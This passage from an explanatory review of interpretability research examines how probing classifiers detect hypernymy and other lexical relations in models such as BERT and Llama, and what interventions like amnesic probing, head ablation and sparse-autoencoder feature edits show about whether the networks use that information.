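| Meronym | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Synonym | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
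| Unrelated | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

No relation scores above 0.27, although the surrogates are better at recognising unrelated pairs. However, subtracting the score of random vectors makes the results for common relations look worse than they are. Hypernyms make up 28% of the examples, so random vectors score 0.24 on them, and no model could score above 0.76 after subtraction. Random vectors score only 0.05 on holonyms. On Garg's proposed scale, Llama covers 33% of the available range for hypernyms and 28% for holonyms, which reverses their order in the table.

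The low scores for synonyms are surprising because language models learn from the contexts in which words appear, and synonyms should appear in similar contexts. Cao and colleagues regard the scores as possible evidence against the old idea in linguistics that a word's meaning can be learned entirely from its contexts, but results from one type of surrogate are weak support for such a broad conclusion.

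For antonyms, fastText does about as well as Llama and clearly better than the other two models. Cao and colleagues suggest that opposites depend on the particular words, and that static vectors hold rich information about those words. But the test words were all new to the surrogate, so it could not have memorised which words are opposites. FastText builds its vectors from pieces of words, which may have helped the surrogate recognise prefixes, as in ability/inability. The data are also limited, because there were only 137 antonym pairs and separating the vocabulary left about nine in each test set. Repeating the procedure with ten different splits makes the average steadier but doesn't add antonyms.

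### Direction and chains

To test whether the surrogate had learned the direction of a relation, Cao and colleagues swapped the words in each pair. They counted a pair as correct only if the surrogate identified the relation in the original order and the reverse relation in the swapped order. For symmetric relations, it had to give the same correct answer both times. After they subtracted the scores for random vectors, Llama scored 0.18 for hypernyms and 0.17 for hyponyms, the best results for any model. No model scored above 0.07 for holonyms or meronyms, or above 0.02 for synonyms. FastText was again ahead on antonyms, with 0.12 against Llama's 0.05.

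Before subtraction, Llama's direction score for hypernyms was 0.25 and its ordinary F1 score was 0.49. If the surrogate had learned that hyponymy is hypernymy reversed, it would tend to get both orders right or both wrong, and the two scores would be close. If its answers to the two orders were unconnected and each was right about half the time, both would be right about a quarter of the time. The direction score of 0.25 looks much more like the second case, although F1 only roughly indicates how often the surrogate was right. Diera and Scherp also found that Llama 3.1 was weak on direction, with swapped words lowering accuracy by 0.07 for hypernyms and 0.24 for hyponyms.

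The chain test used pairs between two and nine steps apart in WordNet. Llama's score, again after subtraction, stayed above 0.10 up to six steps, then declined and was below zero at nine. It averaged 0.15 for hypernyms and 0.12 for hyponyms across all distances. ModernBERT averaged 0.11 and 0.06, while LLaDA and fastText did worse than random vectors on both.

Cao and colleagues think direct pairs are easier because the two words appear in similar contexts. Sentences about gyms and buildings both tend to contain clues that they describe a physical structure, but sentences about "objects" contain few such clues. If so, the surrogate probably relied partly on similarity, which weakens as the words get further apart in the hierarchy, whereas the logical relation does not.

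A low score on the chain test is weak evidence that the language model lacks the longer chains. A surrogate trained only on direct pairs could reasonably learn that "hypernym" means the next word up, and rejecting raven/animal would then be correct by its training labels. But a surrogate that measured only generality could score well, because the test contained only hypernym and hyponym pairs and no unrelated ones.

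### Does the surrogate use the word or its context?

Identifying a word's sense usually requires both the word and its context. Cao and colleagues tested how much each contributes by removing one or both from the hidden states and training new surrogates.

To remove the word, they replaced it with a mask token in ModernBERT and LLaDA, and used the hidden state of the preceding token in Llama. To limit the use of context, they changed the attention weights in two ways. In one version, each token attended only to itself. In the other, each token attended equally to all available tokens, which lets in context but prevents the model from selecting what is relevant. Combining the three context conditions (intact and the two altered versions) with the presence or absence of the word gave six sets of surrogates. They then averaged the losses.

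For hypernyms, removing the word lowered Llama's score by 0.17, while removing the context lowered it by 0.06. Removing the context had the larger effect on ModernBERT (0.15, versus 0.11 for the word) and LLaDA (0.17 versus 0.12). One passage in the paper reverses these results, but the tables and the abstract agree. On the chain test, removing the word lowered Llama's score by 0.24, while removing the context raised it by 0.07. For long chains, the surrogate therefore seems to have used Llama much like a set of static word vectors, with the context acting mostly as noise.

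The comparison between models is not entirely fair because a masked word in ModernBERT still has context on both sides, while the token before a word in Llama has only the preceding text. Removing the word in Llama's case therefore also removes any information the model would have combined with it, which may exaggerate the word's importance.

### Earlier tests of structure

Earlier studies gave a more favourable picture. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, trained surrogates on BERT-large to predict how deep each noun or verb is in WordNet's hierarchy and how many links separate two words. Their surrogate rotates the hidden states with a matrix *V* and then stretches or shrinks each dimension *k* by a factor *s<sub>k</sub>*. The predicted distance between words *i* and *j* is

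$$d(i,j) = \sum_k s_k^2 \left(V^{\top}(h_i - h_j)\right)_k^2$$

The rotation leaves all lengths unchanged, so the factors show which dimensions matter, and dimensions with a factor near zero can be dropped. Predicting depth took 19 of the 1,024 dimensions, and predicting distance took 263. (Cao and colleagues' summary gives about twenty for both.) The rank correlation with WordNet was 0.88 for depth and 0.80 for distance, compared with 0.14 and 0.22 for randomly generated trees. In most layers, the dimensions used for WordNet were separate from those used for grammar, so the surrogate was probably not just using syntax.

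Depth and distance together are enough to identify hypernyms. In a tree, one word is above another exactly when the distance between them equals the difference in their depths. If "raven" and "crow" are at depth 10 and "bird" is at depth 8, "raven" is two links from both of the others, but only "bird" differs from it in depth by two. But a rank correlation of 0.80 does not guarantee that this equation holds for individual pairs.

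The correlations may also overstate what the surrogate learned about meaning. WordNet's hierarchy tends to be deeper for nouns than for verbs, so part of speech alone would predict some of the differences in depth. The surrogate could also have memorised the depths of common words, because a word has the same depth in every sentence and Limisiewicz and Mareček don't mention testing on words that were absent from training.

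Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, tested chains directly. They joined the final hidden states of two words from BERT-base into one list and gave each test pair the label of the most similar training pair. This method has no coefficients to fit. It was right for 72.6% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Given a chain such as humanoid, automaton, artifact, it recognised the indirect pair humanoid/artifact in 66.2% of cases overall, and in 82.4% of cases where it had recognised both direct links. (Some of these "direct" links were themselves several steps long.)

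The rise from 66.2% to 82.4% can be explained without transitivity. The method compares the first words of two pairs with each other, and does the same with the second words. Success on humanoid/automaton suggests that "humanoid" resembles the first words of true pairs in training, and success on automaton/artifact suggests that "artifact" resembles the second words. Both resemblances make success on humanoid/artifact more likely. The negative examples were also unrelated pairs in no particular order, so a surrogate that detected only which word was more general would get all the true pairs and about half of the false ones right, for an accuracy of about 75%.

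### Why indirect pairs make the test easier

Lin and Ng included indirect pairs in training, as did Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021) in *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*. When training and test pairs share words, this makes it possible to infer test pairs just by linking training pairs. In *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language* (2015), a program that followed chains of known pairs, with no learning, classified 88.2% of held-back WordNet pairs correctly, compared with 86.3% for a bilinear model. *New Embedded Representations and Evaluation Protocols for Inferring Transitive Relations* (2018) therefore proposed a test that gives no credit for linking known pairs.

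Separating the vocabulary prevents this shortcut, because no chain of training pairs can reach a test word. But indirect pairs in the training set still let the surrogate learn what distant pairs look like. A surrogate trained on sparrow/animal and hammer/object as hypernym pairs can recognise raven/organism as another pair of the same type, without extending anything it learned from direct pairs. This probably explains why Lin and Ng's accuracy on true pairs was almost as high at four steps (65.6%) as at one (65.8%), whereas Cao and colleagues' scores fell with distance.

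Methods that learn word vectors from WordNet itself show how large the effect can be. *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings* (2018) introduced a test that varies the share of indirect pairs in training. In its version of WordNet, 578,477 of the 661,127 noun pairs are indirect. In *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025), Moreira, Marinho and colleagues report that the cone method's F1 score rose from 32.4% with no indirect pairs in training to 84.9% with a tenth of them and 93.8% with half. The training and test pairs for these methods share words, so the increase reflects both shortcuts.

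Rebuilding a whole hierarchy is a harder test than judging pairs. Aspillaga and colleagues trained a surrogate with one hidden layer and tested it on concepts it had not seen in training. Its F1 scores for pairs ranged from 0.77 for Word2Vec's static vectors to 0.84 for RoBERTa. They then used its predictions to arrange 46 new concepts in a tree. The best tree, from BERT-large, still needed about 49 edits to match the correct one, compared with 59 for Word2Vec. It captured the main categories but not the finer relations, even though most of the pairwise judgments were right.

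### Transfer to new data

A surrogate that has learned a relation should also detect it in data from another source. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) ran this type of test on a different property, the writing proficiency of language learners, in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*. They took 6,049 essays, each labelled with a proficiency level, from nine collections in seven languages, and trained five types of surrogate on hidden states from seven models.

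The scores below measure agreement with the labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with large errors counting more than small ones. When the test essays came from the same collections as the training essays, the surrogates averaged 0.587, and a baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length scored 0.446. When the test essays came from a collection the surrogates had not seen, their average fell to 0.379 and the baseline's to 0.336, so most of the advantage of using hidden states disappeared. Neither more flexible surrogates nor a different choice of layer solved the problem.

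The surrogates had probably learned what was typical of each collection, such as its language and essay topics, and which levels were common there. But differences in labeling may partly explain the result. Levels in one collection were based on the course each student attended, and levels in another on judges' comparisons of pairs of essays, so the same level may not mean the same thing in both.

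For hypernyms, a comparable test would train the surrogate on WordNet pairs in one collection of texts and test it on category entries from feature norms in another. Using only test pairs on which WordNet and the norms agree would rule out label disagreements as the cause of a low score. Even a small change of wording can lower accuracy substantially. When Diera and Scherp tested their surrogates for Llama 3.1 on a new sentence pattern, accuracy averaged over the layers fell by 25 percentage points, although it held up at the best layer.

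### Wrong layer or wrong surrogate?

A low score on any of these tests may mean that the researcher tested the wrong layer. Cao and colleagues' main results come from the final layer, which Llama must use to predict the next token. Other studies found hypernyms easier to detect in earlier layers. The best layers for Limisiewicz and Mareček were roughly 6 to 8 of BERT-large's 24. For Aspillaga and colleagues, the best was layer 6 of 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and layer 13 of 48 in the largest.

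The surrogate may also have the wrong form. Aspillaga and colleagues could not recover WordNet's structure with linear methods and concluded that language models don't encode meaning linearly. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogates could not detect a nonlinear encoding. But a more flexible surrogate won't necessarily help, because Ravichander and colleagues' small neural network did little better than guessing on new words.

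A bilinear surrogate cannot get both chains and direction right for all possible vectors. *A Critical Examination of RESCAL for Completion of Knowledge Bases* (Rastogi and Van Durme, 2016) proves that if a bilinear score is transitive for all possible vectors, its matrix must be symmetric, so it would have to accept bird/raven whenever it accepted raven/bird.

It can still get both right for a limited set of words, as in the example with "raven", "bird" and "animal". If "entity" is added at (−2, −1), the score is 2 for animal/entity and 1 for bird/entity, but −1 for raven/entity, so the surrogate fails on the longest chain, from "raven" to "entity". Moving "entity" to (−1, 1) would correct this, but a surrogate can't move the words, because the language model has already fixed their hidden states.

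Rastogi and Van Durme tested how serious the limit is by learning both the vectors and the matrices for about 16,000 kinds of living thing in WordNet. Even when they trained on every pair, 50-number vectors recovered only 71% of the true pairs, and 400-number vectors recovered 89%. In a more usual set-up with a random sample of false pairs, the 50-number vectors accepted all the true pairs and rejected 93% of the false ones, but they rejected only 58% of the reversed ones. A random sample contains very few reversed pairs, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

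Llama's 4,096 numbers per word leave much more room, so this limit alone may not explain Cao and colleagues' low scores. Their surrogate may also have overfit, since it had 117 million parameters and the data contained only 3,571 distinct hypernym pairs. A researcher could test this by training the same surrogate, with the same number of pairs, on vectors of the same length that are known to contain the hierarchy, such as ones built from WordNet. If the surrogate also failed on those, its low score on Llama would not be evidence that Llama lacks the relation.

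## Checking whether the network uses the information

A surrogate can pass every test described so far and still describe information that the network does not use. The attention scores that GPT-2's mask discards are the clearest case, because a surrogate can read them but no later part of the network receives them. Most signals are harder to judge, because later layers receive them but may or may not depend on the part that the surrogate picked out.

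To check whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene inside it. The usual methods are to remove a property from the hidden states, switch off attention heads, and add or delete individual features.

### Information that a task does not need

Belinkov's example of networks that hold information they have no use for comes from Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help. They then trained a small surrogate to predict the tense of new sentences from the networks' sentence vectors. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but the surrogate was right 82.8% of the time for one of the recurrent networks. It was right 82.9% of the time for the same type of network trained on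 an equal number of sentences with mixed tenses.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. Both are still above chance, so the networks held some information about tense either way. In an artificial version of the task, the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, and a surrogate could still identify which strings contained it. Networks with smaller hidden states held less of this incidental information.

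These networks were small and of older designs, so the result applies only partly to BERT. Predicting missing words is such a broad task that almost any property of language could help with some predictions, so hypernymy is more likely to be useful to BERT than tense was to these networks. But the surrogate's score is not evidence that hypernymy is useful to BERT, because the score for tense was the same whether or not tense could help.

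### Removing a property from the hidden states

If a network uses a property, removing it should make the network's predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT-base. They trained a linear surrogate to predict a property from the hidden states, then removed the direction that the surrogate relied on. For a single list of coefficients *w*, the altered hidden state is

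$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

For example, if *h* is (3, 1) and *w* is (1, 1), the altered state is (1, −1). The surrogate's score for it is 1 − 1 = 0. Every other altered state also scores 0, so this surrogate can no longer distinguish them. A new surrogate might find the property in another direction, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the process until a new surrogate did hardly better than always choosing the most common label. They then gave the altered states to BERT's final word-prediction step. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

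The table shows their results for masked words, in percent. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 57% of these words correctly.

| Property | Surrogate's accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 71.2 | 11.4 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 78.3 | 13.2 | 675 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
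| Part of speech (12 types) | 84.4 | 31.8 | 240 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Type of named entity | 90.7 | 86.1 | 95 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 35 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 58.5 | 52 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

The surrogate could easily tell where phrases start, but removing that information lowered BERT's score by less than one point. Removing entity types lowered it by about nine points, even though the surrogate predicted them barely better than always guessing the most common label would. When the words were visible instead of masked, the rank correlation between how well a property could be decoded and how much BERT relied on it was about 0.09. Six properties are too few for a reliable correlation, but the phrase-start result alone shows that BERT's last step need not depend on information a surrogate can decode there.

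The first row can't show anything about dependencies, because BERT-base's hidden states have only 768 dimensions and removing 820 directions leaves nothing. This also explains why the random control did equally badly.

Measuring BERT's predictions also revealed what it used part-of-speech information for, which no surrogate score could have shown. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 types, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In the sentences they inspected, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". The information apparently helped BERT recognise where a sentence needs a grammatical word.

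They also removed properties from earlier layers and let the rest of BERT run. A property did not always matter most in the layers where it was easiest to extract. For masked words, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but surrogates could extract that information accurately only towards the last layers. For visible words, later layers largely restored the removed property. When it was removed from any of the first seven layers, surrogates on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The procedure removes only what a linear surrogate can detect, and BERT could evidently rebuild the property from the remaining information.

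### Why removal can damage the wrong information

Using a surrogate to remove a property from a network's representations can also remove information about other properties. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a surrogate may use information about other properties even when the signal for the target property is enough to predict it perfectly.

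Suppose each hidden state has two numbers. The first is positive for hypernym pairs and negative for other pairs, but the network ignores it. The network uses the second to predict the next word. The two numbers are correlated, and the examples closest to the boundary are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A surrogate that uses only the first number separates these examples with a margin of 1 on each side. One that weights both equally has a margin of √2. Training that favours wide margins, as logistic regression does if it runs long enough on perfectly separable data, will produce the second surrogate.

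Removing its direction, (1, 1), turns the hidden state (2, 0.5) into (0.75, −0.75). The second number has changed sign, so the network may predict a different word. A researcher would then conclude that the network had used hypernymy, even though it ignored the number that recorded hypernymy.

Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They trained classifiers that could not have learned to rely on a property, because it never varied in the training data. One was a version of RoBERTa that judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". They then applied the removal procedure using data in which negation and contradiction were correlated. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to the level of guessing. On two collections of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. In each case, someone using amnesic probing would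 have wrongly concluded that the classifier used the property.

The random-direction control doesn't solve this, because random directions are unlikely to contain the correlated information. Another control by Elazar and colleagues helps more. After removing a property, they gave the correct labels back to BERT and retrained its word-prediction step. Accuracy recovered to 66.5% for the 12 parts of speech, which is higher than before the removal, and to 59.5% for the 45 finer types. This makes it plausible that most of the damage came from losing part-of-speech information, although the retraining itself may have made up for some of the other losses.

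Removing a surrogate's directions is more likely to harm unrelated predictions for hypernymy than for parts of speech. A hypernym surrogate may depend on how similar two words are and how general each one is, and BERT probably needs both kinds of information for many predictions unrelated to hypernymy. A researcher who removes the surrogate's directions should therefore also measure predictions that don't depend on the relation. If those get worse too, the removal was not specific enough.

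### Switching off attention heads

Researchers can use a surrogate trained on attention weights to choose which heads to test. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) switched off heads by replacing their outputs with zeros. They did this one at a time for each of the 96 heads that process the source sentence in a translation model. Translation quality changed significantly for only 8 heads, and for half of those it improved.

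They also studied a BERT trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They could remove all but one head from any one of its 12 layers without a significant loss of accuracy. Across the whole network, they could remove up to 40% of the heads with no noticeable effect. Removing more made accuracy drop sharply, so heads that seem dispensable individually are not all dispensable together.

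Attention heads with recognisable roles seem to matter more than others, at least in translation. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) identified heads that attend to neighbouring words or to words in a particular grammatical relation. In an English-to-Russian model, for example, one head linked verbs to their direct objects 78% of the time, compared with 41% for always choosing the most common relative position. They then trained the model with a penalty on the number of active heads. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered its score on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points, and the heads with recognisable roles were the last to be removed.

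This is better evidence of use than a high coefficient in a surrogate. But Voita and colleagues kept training the model while removing heads, so the remaining heads could learn to do what the removed ones had done. Their result therefore describes what is enough for a smaller network, which may differ from what the original network relied on.

Neither study tested a semantic relation. The obvious experiment is to switch off a head that a hypernym surrogate relies on and see whether BERT still completes "A raven is a kind of" with "bird". But this would also remove anything the head does that is unrelated to hypernyms, so blocking only its attention between the two nouns in a sentence would be more precise.

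### Four relations in three language models

Diera and Scherp carried out the most detailed recent intervention on lexical relations. They took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, along with 1,000 unrelated pairs, and trained linear surrogates on three models. Pythia-70M is a small model built for interpretability research, and the other two were the smallest GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. These are the accuracies at the best layer, where guessing would give 0.20:

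| Class | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Antonym | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hypernym | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Hyponym | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

The four relations have the same order of difficulty in all three models. The surrogates detected more than overall similarity, because in most layers the vectors of synonyms and antonyms had about the same cosine similarity within each pair.

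Surrogates generally did best on a layer's full output, which combines the output of the attention heads with that of a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. In Llama, the heads' output alone was somewhat less informative than the feed-forward network's. This comparison used what the heads add to the hidden states, so it doesn't show how well surrogates would have done on attention weights.

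Diera and Scherp conclude that most of the signal is in the middle layers, but their other claim, that it is spread through the network, is safer. They locate the signal by averaging the layers' positions, weighted by the surrogate's accuracy at each layer. This average would fall exactly in the middle if accuracy were the same in every layer, and their accuracies varied little. For antonyms in Llama, the mean accuracy over all layers was 0.91 and the maximum was 0.98.

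Their word-order test has a similar difficulty. They reversed the test pairs and swapped the labels "hypernym" and "hyponym" to match. In Llama, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for pairs originally labelled "hypernym" and from 0.89 to 0.65 for pairs originally labelled "hyponym". The smaller models showed the same pattern. Diera and Scherp take this to mean that the models represent hypernymy more robustly than hyponymy.

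However, a reversed hyponym pair is a hypernym pair. The surrogate recognised 88% of the original hypernym pairs but only 65% of those made by reversing hyponym pairs, so the larger drop is a failure to recognise hypernyms. Since the two sets of pairs did not overlap, the surrogate may have partly learned which kinds of words appeared in each set. That would explain the gap even if Llama represents the two relations in the same way.

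### Adding and deleting features

To intervene, Diera and Scherp used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

$$h \approx \sum_{j} f_j\, d_j + c$$

Each *d<sub>j</sub>* is a direction, *f<sub>j</sub>* is the strength of the corresponding feature, and *c* is a constant vector. There are many more features than numbers in the hidden state, but few are active at a time. Researchers hope this sparsity will make each feature correspond to one recognisable concept. They can delete a feature by setting its strength to zero, or inject an inactive one by giving it a nonzero strength.

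The autoencoders in this study had 32,768 features. Diera and Scherp trained a linear surrogate on them and selected the features with the largest coefficients for each relation, whether positive or negative. For Llama they used 256, which is less than 1% of the total. They injected a relation's features into the representations of unrelated pairs and deleted them from pairs that really had the relation. Each time, they recorded which of the four relations the surrogate then preferred:

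| Relation in Llama 3.1 8B | Flips after injection | Drops after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Antonym | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Hypernym | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Hyponym | 0.75 | 0.41 |

A flip rate of 0.69 means the share of unrelated pairs labelled "hypernym" rose by 69 percentage points. A drop rate of 0.35 means 35% of the hypernym pairs went from the correct label to a wrong one. In the smaller models, flip rates were at most 0.25 and drop rates at most 0.21. Injecting or deleting the same number of random features had less than a tenth of the effect.

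These numbers look like strong evidence that the features matter, but they show only that the features matter to the surrogate. The surrogate's score for relation *t* is a weighted sum of the feature strengths, so if β<sub>t,j</sub> is the coefficient of feature *j*, deleting a set of features *K* changes the score by

$$\Delta z_t = -\sum_{j \in K} \beta_{t,j}\, f_j$$

Suppose the score has an intercept of zero and depends on three features with coefficients 3, 2 and 0.1 and strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 1. The score is then 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 2, and deleting the first feature lowers it by 1.5. We can calculate this drop from the coefficients and the recorded strengths, without running any further part of Llama.

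The result is also close to guaranteed, because the chosen features had the largest coefficients. Most random features have smaller coefficients, and most are inactive for any given sentence, so they were bound to have less effect. The flip rates are near their limit. With four relations, an unrelated pair already has any given label a quarter of the time on average, so the average flip rate can't be much above 0.75, and in Llama it was 0.72.

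The same reasoning applies to the finding that hypernymy is easy to inject but hard to delete. Diera and Scherp suggest that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly across many features. That is possible, but the surrogate could also explain the result. A surrogate with many overlapping inputs can spread its coefficients over them, so deleting the top 256 features would leave much of its score intact. The drop rates also depend on how often the surrogate was right initially, which was more often for antonyms than for synonyms, so its score on antonyms could fall further.

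Diera and Scherp describe the effects as causal only for the surrogate. They make no claim about Llama's word predictions, which they leave to future work.

### What next-word predictions would add

To test whether Llama uses the features, a researcher would put the altered hidden state back into the model, let the remaining layers run, and measure the probabilities of the next word. After "A raven is a kind of", a useful measure is

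$$D = \log p(\text{bird}) - \log p(\text{crow})$$

If the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.01 before the deletion and 0.10 and 0.05 afterwards, *D* falls from log 40, or about 3.7, to log 2, or about 0.7. The model has then lost most of its preference for the hypernym.

This test is informative because it can fail. Llama's later layers never received the WordNet labels, so large coefficients in the surrogate do not guarantee any change in *D*. The features might have no effect on the later layers, or they might affect something other than hypernyms.

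The random-feature control would also become more meaningful, provided the random features were about as active as the selected ones. Another control would be a prompt such as "The capital of France is". If deleting the hypernym features also made "Paris" much less likely, the deletion probably damaged Llama's predictions in general.

The sentences would also need to change. Diera and Scherp selected their features using neutral sentences, and those features may not work in sentences that call for a hypernym. When they tested the injection on a new neutral pattern, "A occurs with B", the average flip rate fell from 0.72 to 0.48 even on the surrogate's own output.

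### When surrogates and behaviour disagree

An easier check is to compare a surrogate's answers with the network's own predictions, without changing anything inside the network. Two studies from 2026 did this for grammar and found that neither the surrogate nor the network was consistently better.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained linear surrogates to distinguish 50,000 ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They tested the surrogates on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On three English collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the surrogates separated the two kinds better than the models' sentence probabilities did. On Dutch pairs of nearly identical sentences, the probabilities did better. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the grammatical sentence had the higher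 probability in 84% of pairs, while the surrogate scored it higher in 77%. On a similar Chinese test, the surrogate did better, at 69% compared with 65%.

In English, the surrogates' scores had a rank correlation of 0.09 to 0.47 with the sentence probabilities. The hidden states did contain information about probability, since another linear model could recover 51% to 68% of its variation from the last token alone. The grammar surrogates were evidently detecting something other than probability. They were also worse than probability at telling plausible from implausible sentences, as expected of surrogates trained on grammar.

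Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, compared the probabilities of 25 models with an even simpler surrogate, the difference between the average hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On English sentence pairs, the surrogate did between 13.4 points worse and 6.9 points better than the model's probabilities, and it tended to do better on larger models. In nearly all the models, the surrogate was better at detecting some kinds of grammatical error and the probabilities were better at detecting others.

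When the surrogate does better, this does not necessarily mean that the network has knowledge it does not use, because a sentence's probability also depends on its length, the rarity of its words and the plausibility of what it says. A network could use grammar in every prediction and still give a low probability to a grammatical sentence full of rare words. Comparing nearly identical sentences reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The same caveat applies to Li and Kim's more careful conclusion that grammatical information in the hidden states does not necessarily carry through to the output probabilities.

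The result is easier to interpret when the surrogate fails but the network's probabilities reliably favour the grammatical sentence. The network must then compute something that distinguishes that sentence from the ungrammatical one, and the surrogate has missed it. Li and Kim's surrogate read only the last token's hidden state at the final layer, whereas the probability of a sentence combines predictions at every word. A surrogate's low score is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks the knowledge.

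For hypernyms, a researcher could check pair by pair whether the surrogate and the network make the same mistakes. If the surrogate misclassified raven/bird but Llama confidently completed "A raven is a kind of" with "bird", Llama must have used information that the surrogate did not find. Agreement would be some evidence that both used the same information, but not proof, since easy pairs tend to be easy for any method.

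### Is unused knowledge still knowledge?

Some researchers would reply that use is the wrong standard. People know many facts that never affect what they do, and a language model may likewise have learned that ravens are birds without needing that fact for the sentences in a particular test. Ravichander and colleagues themselves accept a version of this defence, which is that a probe can show what information is available to another system built on a network's representations, however that information got there.

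This argument is convincing for practical purposes such as monitoring, but it counts too much as knowledge, because surrogates can extract some information even from an untrained network, which has learned nothing. A person who knows a fact but never uses it could still act on it if needed, whereas the network may be unable to use information that only the researcher's small surrogate model can extract.

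A reasonable middle position is to require that the network can use the information in at least some contexts, though not in every prediction. Prompts can often establish this without a surrogate. If BERT completes sentences about many animals with the right category, it has some knowledge of those categories, wherever that knowledge is stored. A surrogate is supposed to show the location and form of the knowledge, and it succeeds only if the network uses the information the surrogate describes. If BERT's predictions depend on a different signal, the surrogate has described the wrong part of the network, even if BERT knows that ravens are birds.

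### What a failed intervention proves

Removing the signal may leave the network's predictions unchanged. Ravichander and colleagues argue that such a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, because a network that performs equally well without a property does not need it. That reasoning is sound only if the property is gone from the whole network.

Heads in a network can overlap, just as a surrogate's inputs can. If two heads both mark hypernyms and a later layer needs only one of the marks, the prediction fails only when the researcher switches off both heads. Michel and colleagues report experiments suggesting that such overlap is common, and they describe a head whose removal has no effect as redundant "given the rest of the model".

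A failed intervention is stronger evidence that the network does not use a property if the researcher removes overlapping heads as a group, or removes the property from several layers at once. The researcher can also train a new, more flexible surrogate on the later layers to check that they have not restored the property. The same method should change the network's predictions when applied to a property known to matter. If it does not, the intervention may be too weak.

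Removing more of the signal also makes accidental damage more likely. To remove grammatical dependencies, Elazar and colleagues had to remove so many directions that no other information survived. Injection avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require finding every copy of the information. A researcher could add hypernym features to a sentence about a raven and a table and see whether Llama treats tables as a category of bird-like things. But the unchanged copies may outweigh the added features, and strong additions can produce hidden states that never occur in normal text. Copying the hidden state of "bird" from another sentence would be more realistic, but it would also transfer everything else the state contains about birds.

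## Fitting the surrogate to the network's behaviour instead of human labels

Most of the surrogates described so far learned from human labels, and researchers compared them with the network's own answers only afterwards, if at all. Researchers can instead train a surrogate on the network's answers, so that it learns to predict the network's output for a pair such as raven/bird, whether or not that output is correct. They then measure the surrogate's fidelity, which is the share of cases in which its answer matches the network's.

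The two targets differ only where the network makes mistakes. Suppose a network classifies ten word pairs and gets eight right, but accepts whale/fish and rejects yacht/boat:

| Surrogate | Whale/fish | Yacht/boat | Other eight pairs | Agreement with labels | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rejects | Accepts | All correct | 100% | 80% |
| B | Accepts | Rejects | All correct | 80% | 100% |

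Surrogate B describes the network better than A does, even though A is the better classifier. A surrogate can also be as accurate as the network without behaving like it. For example, a third surrogate that agreed with 80% of the labels but made its two mistakes on different pairs from the network would have a fidelity of only 60%.

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear surrogates to imitate Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Each surrogate received the model's hidden state for a sentence on its own. It was trained to reproduce the probabilities the model gave to a few possible answers when the prompt also included a question about the sentence, such as what tense it was in. Llama was poor at telling subjective statements from objective ones, but surrogates on its middle layers could approximately reproduce its wrong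 answers.

Matching probabilities is stricter than matching the top answer. Valer and colleagues trained their surrogates to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one sentence is

$$d = \sum_{y} p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

where *p* is the model's probability for each answer and *q* is the surrogate's. If the model gives "past" 0.6 and "present" 0.4, and the surrogate gives them 0.9 and 0.1, both prefer "past", but the divergence is 0.31 instead of 0. On questions about tense, the average divergence was about 0.02 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma.

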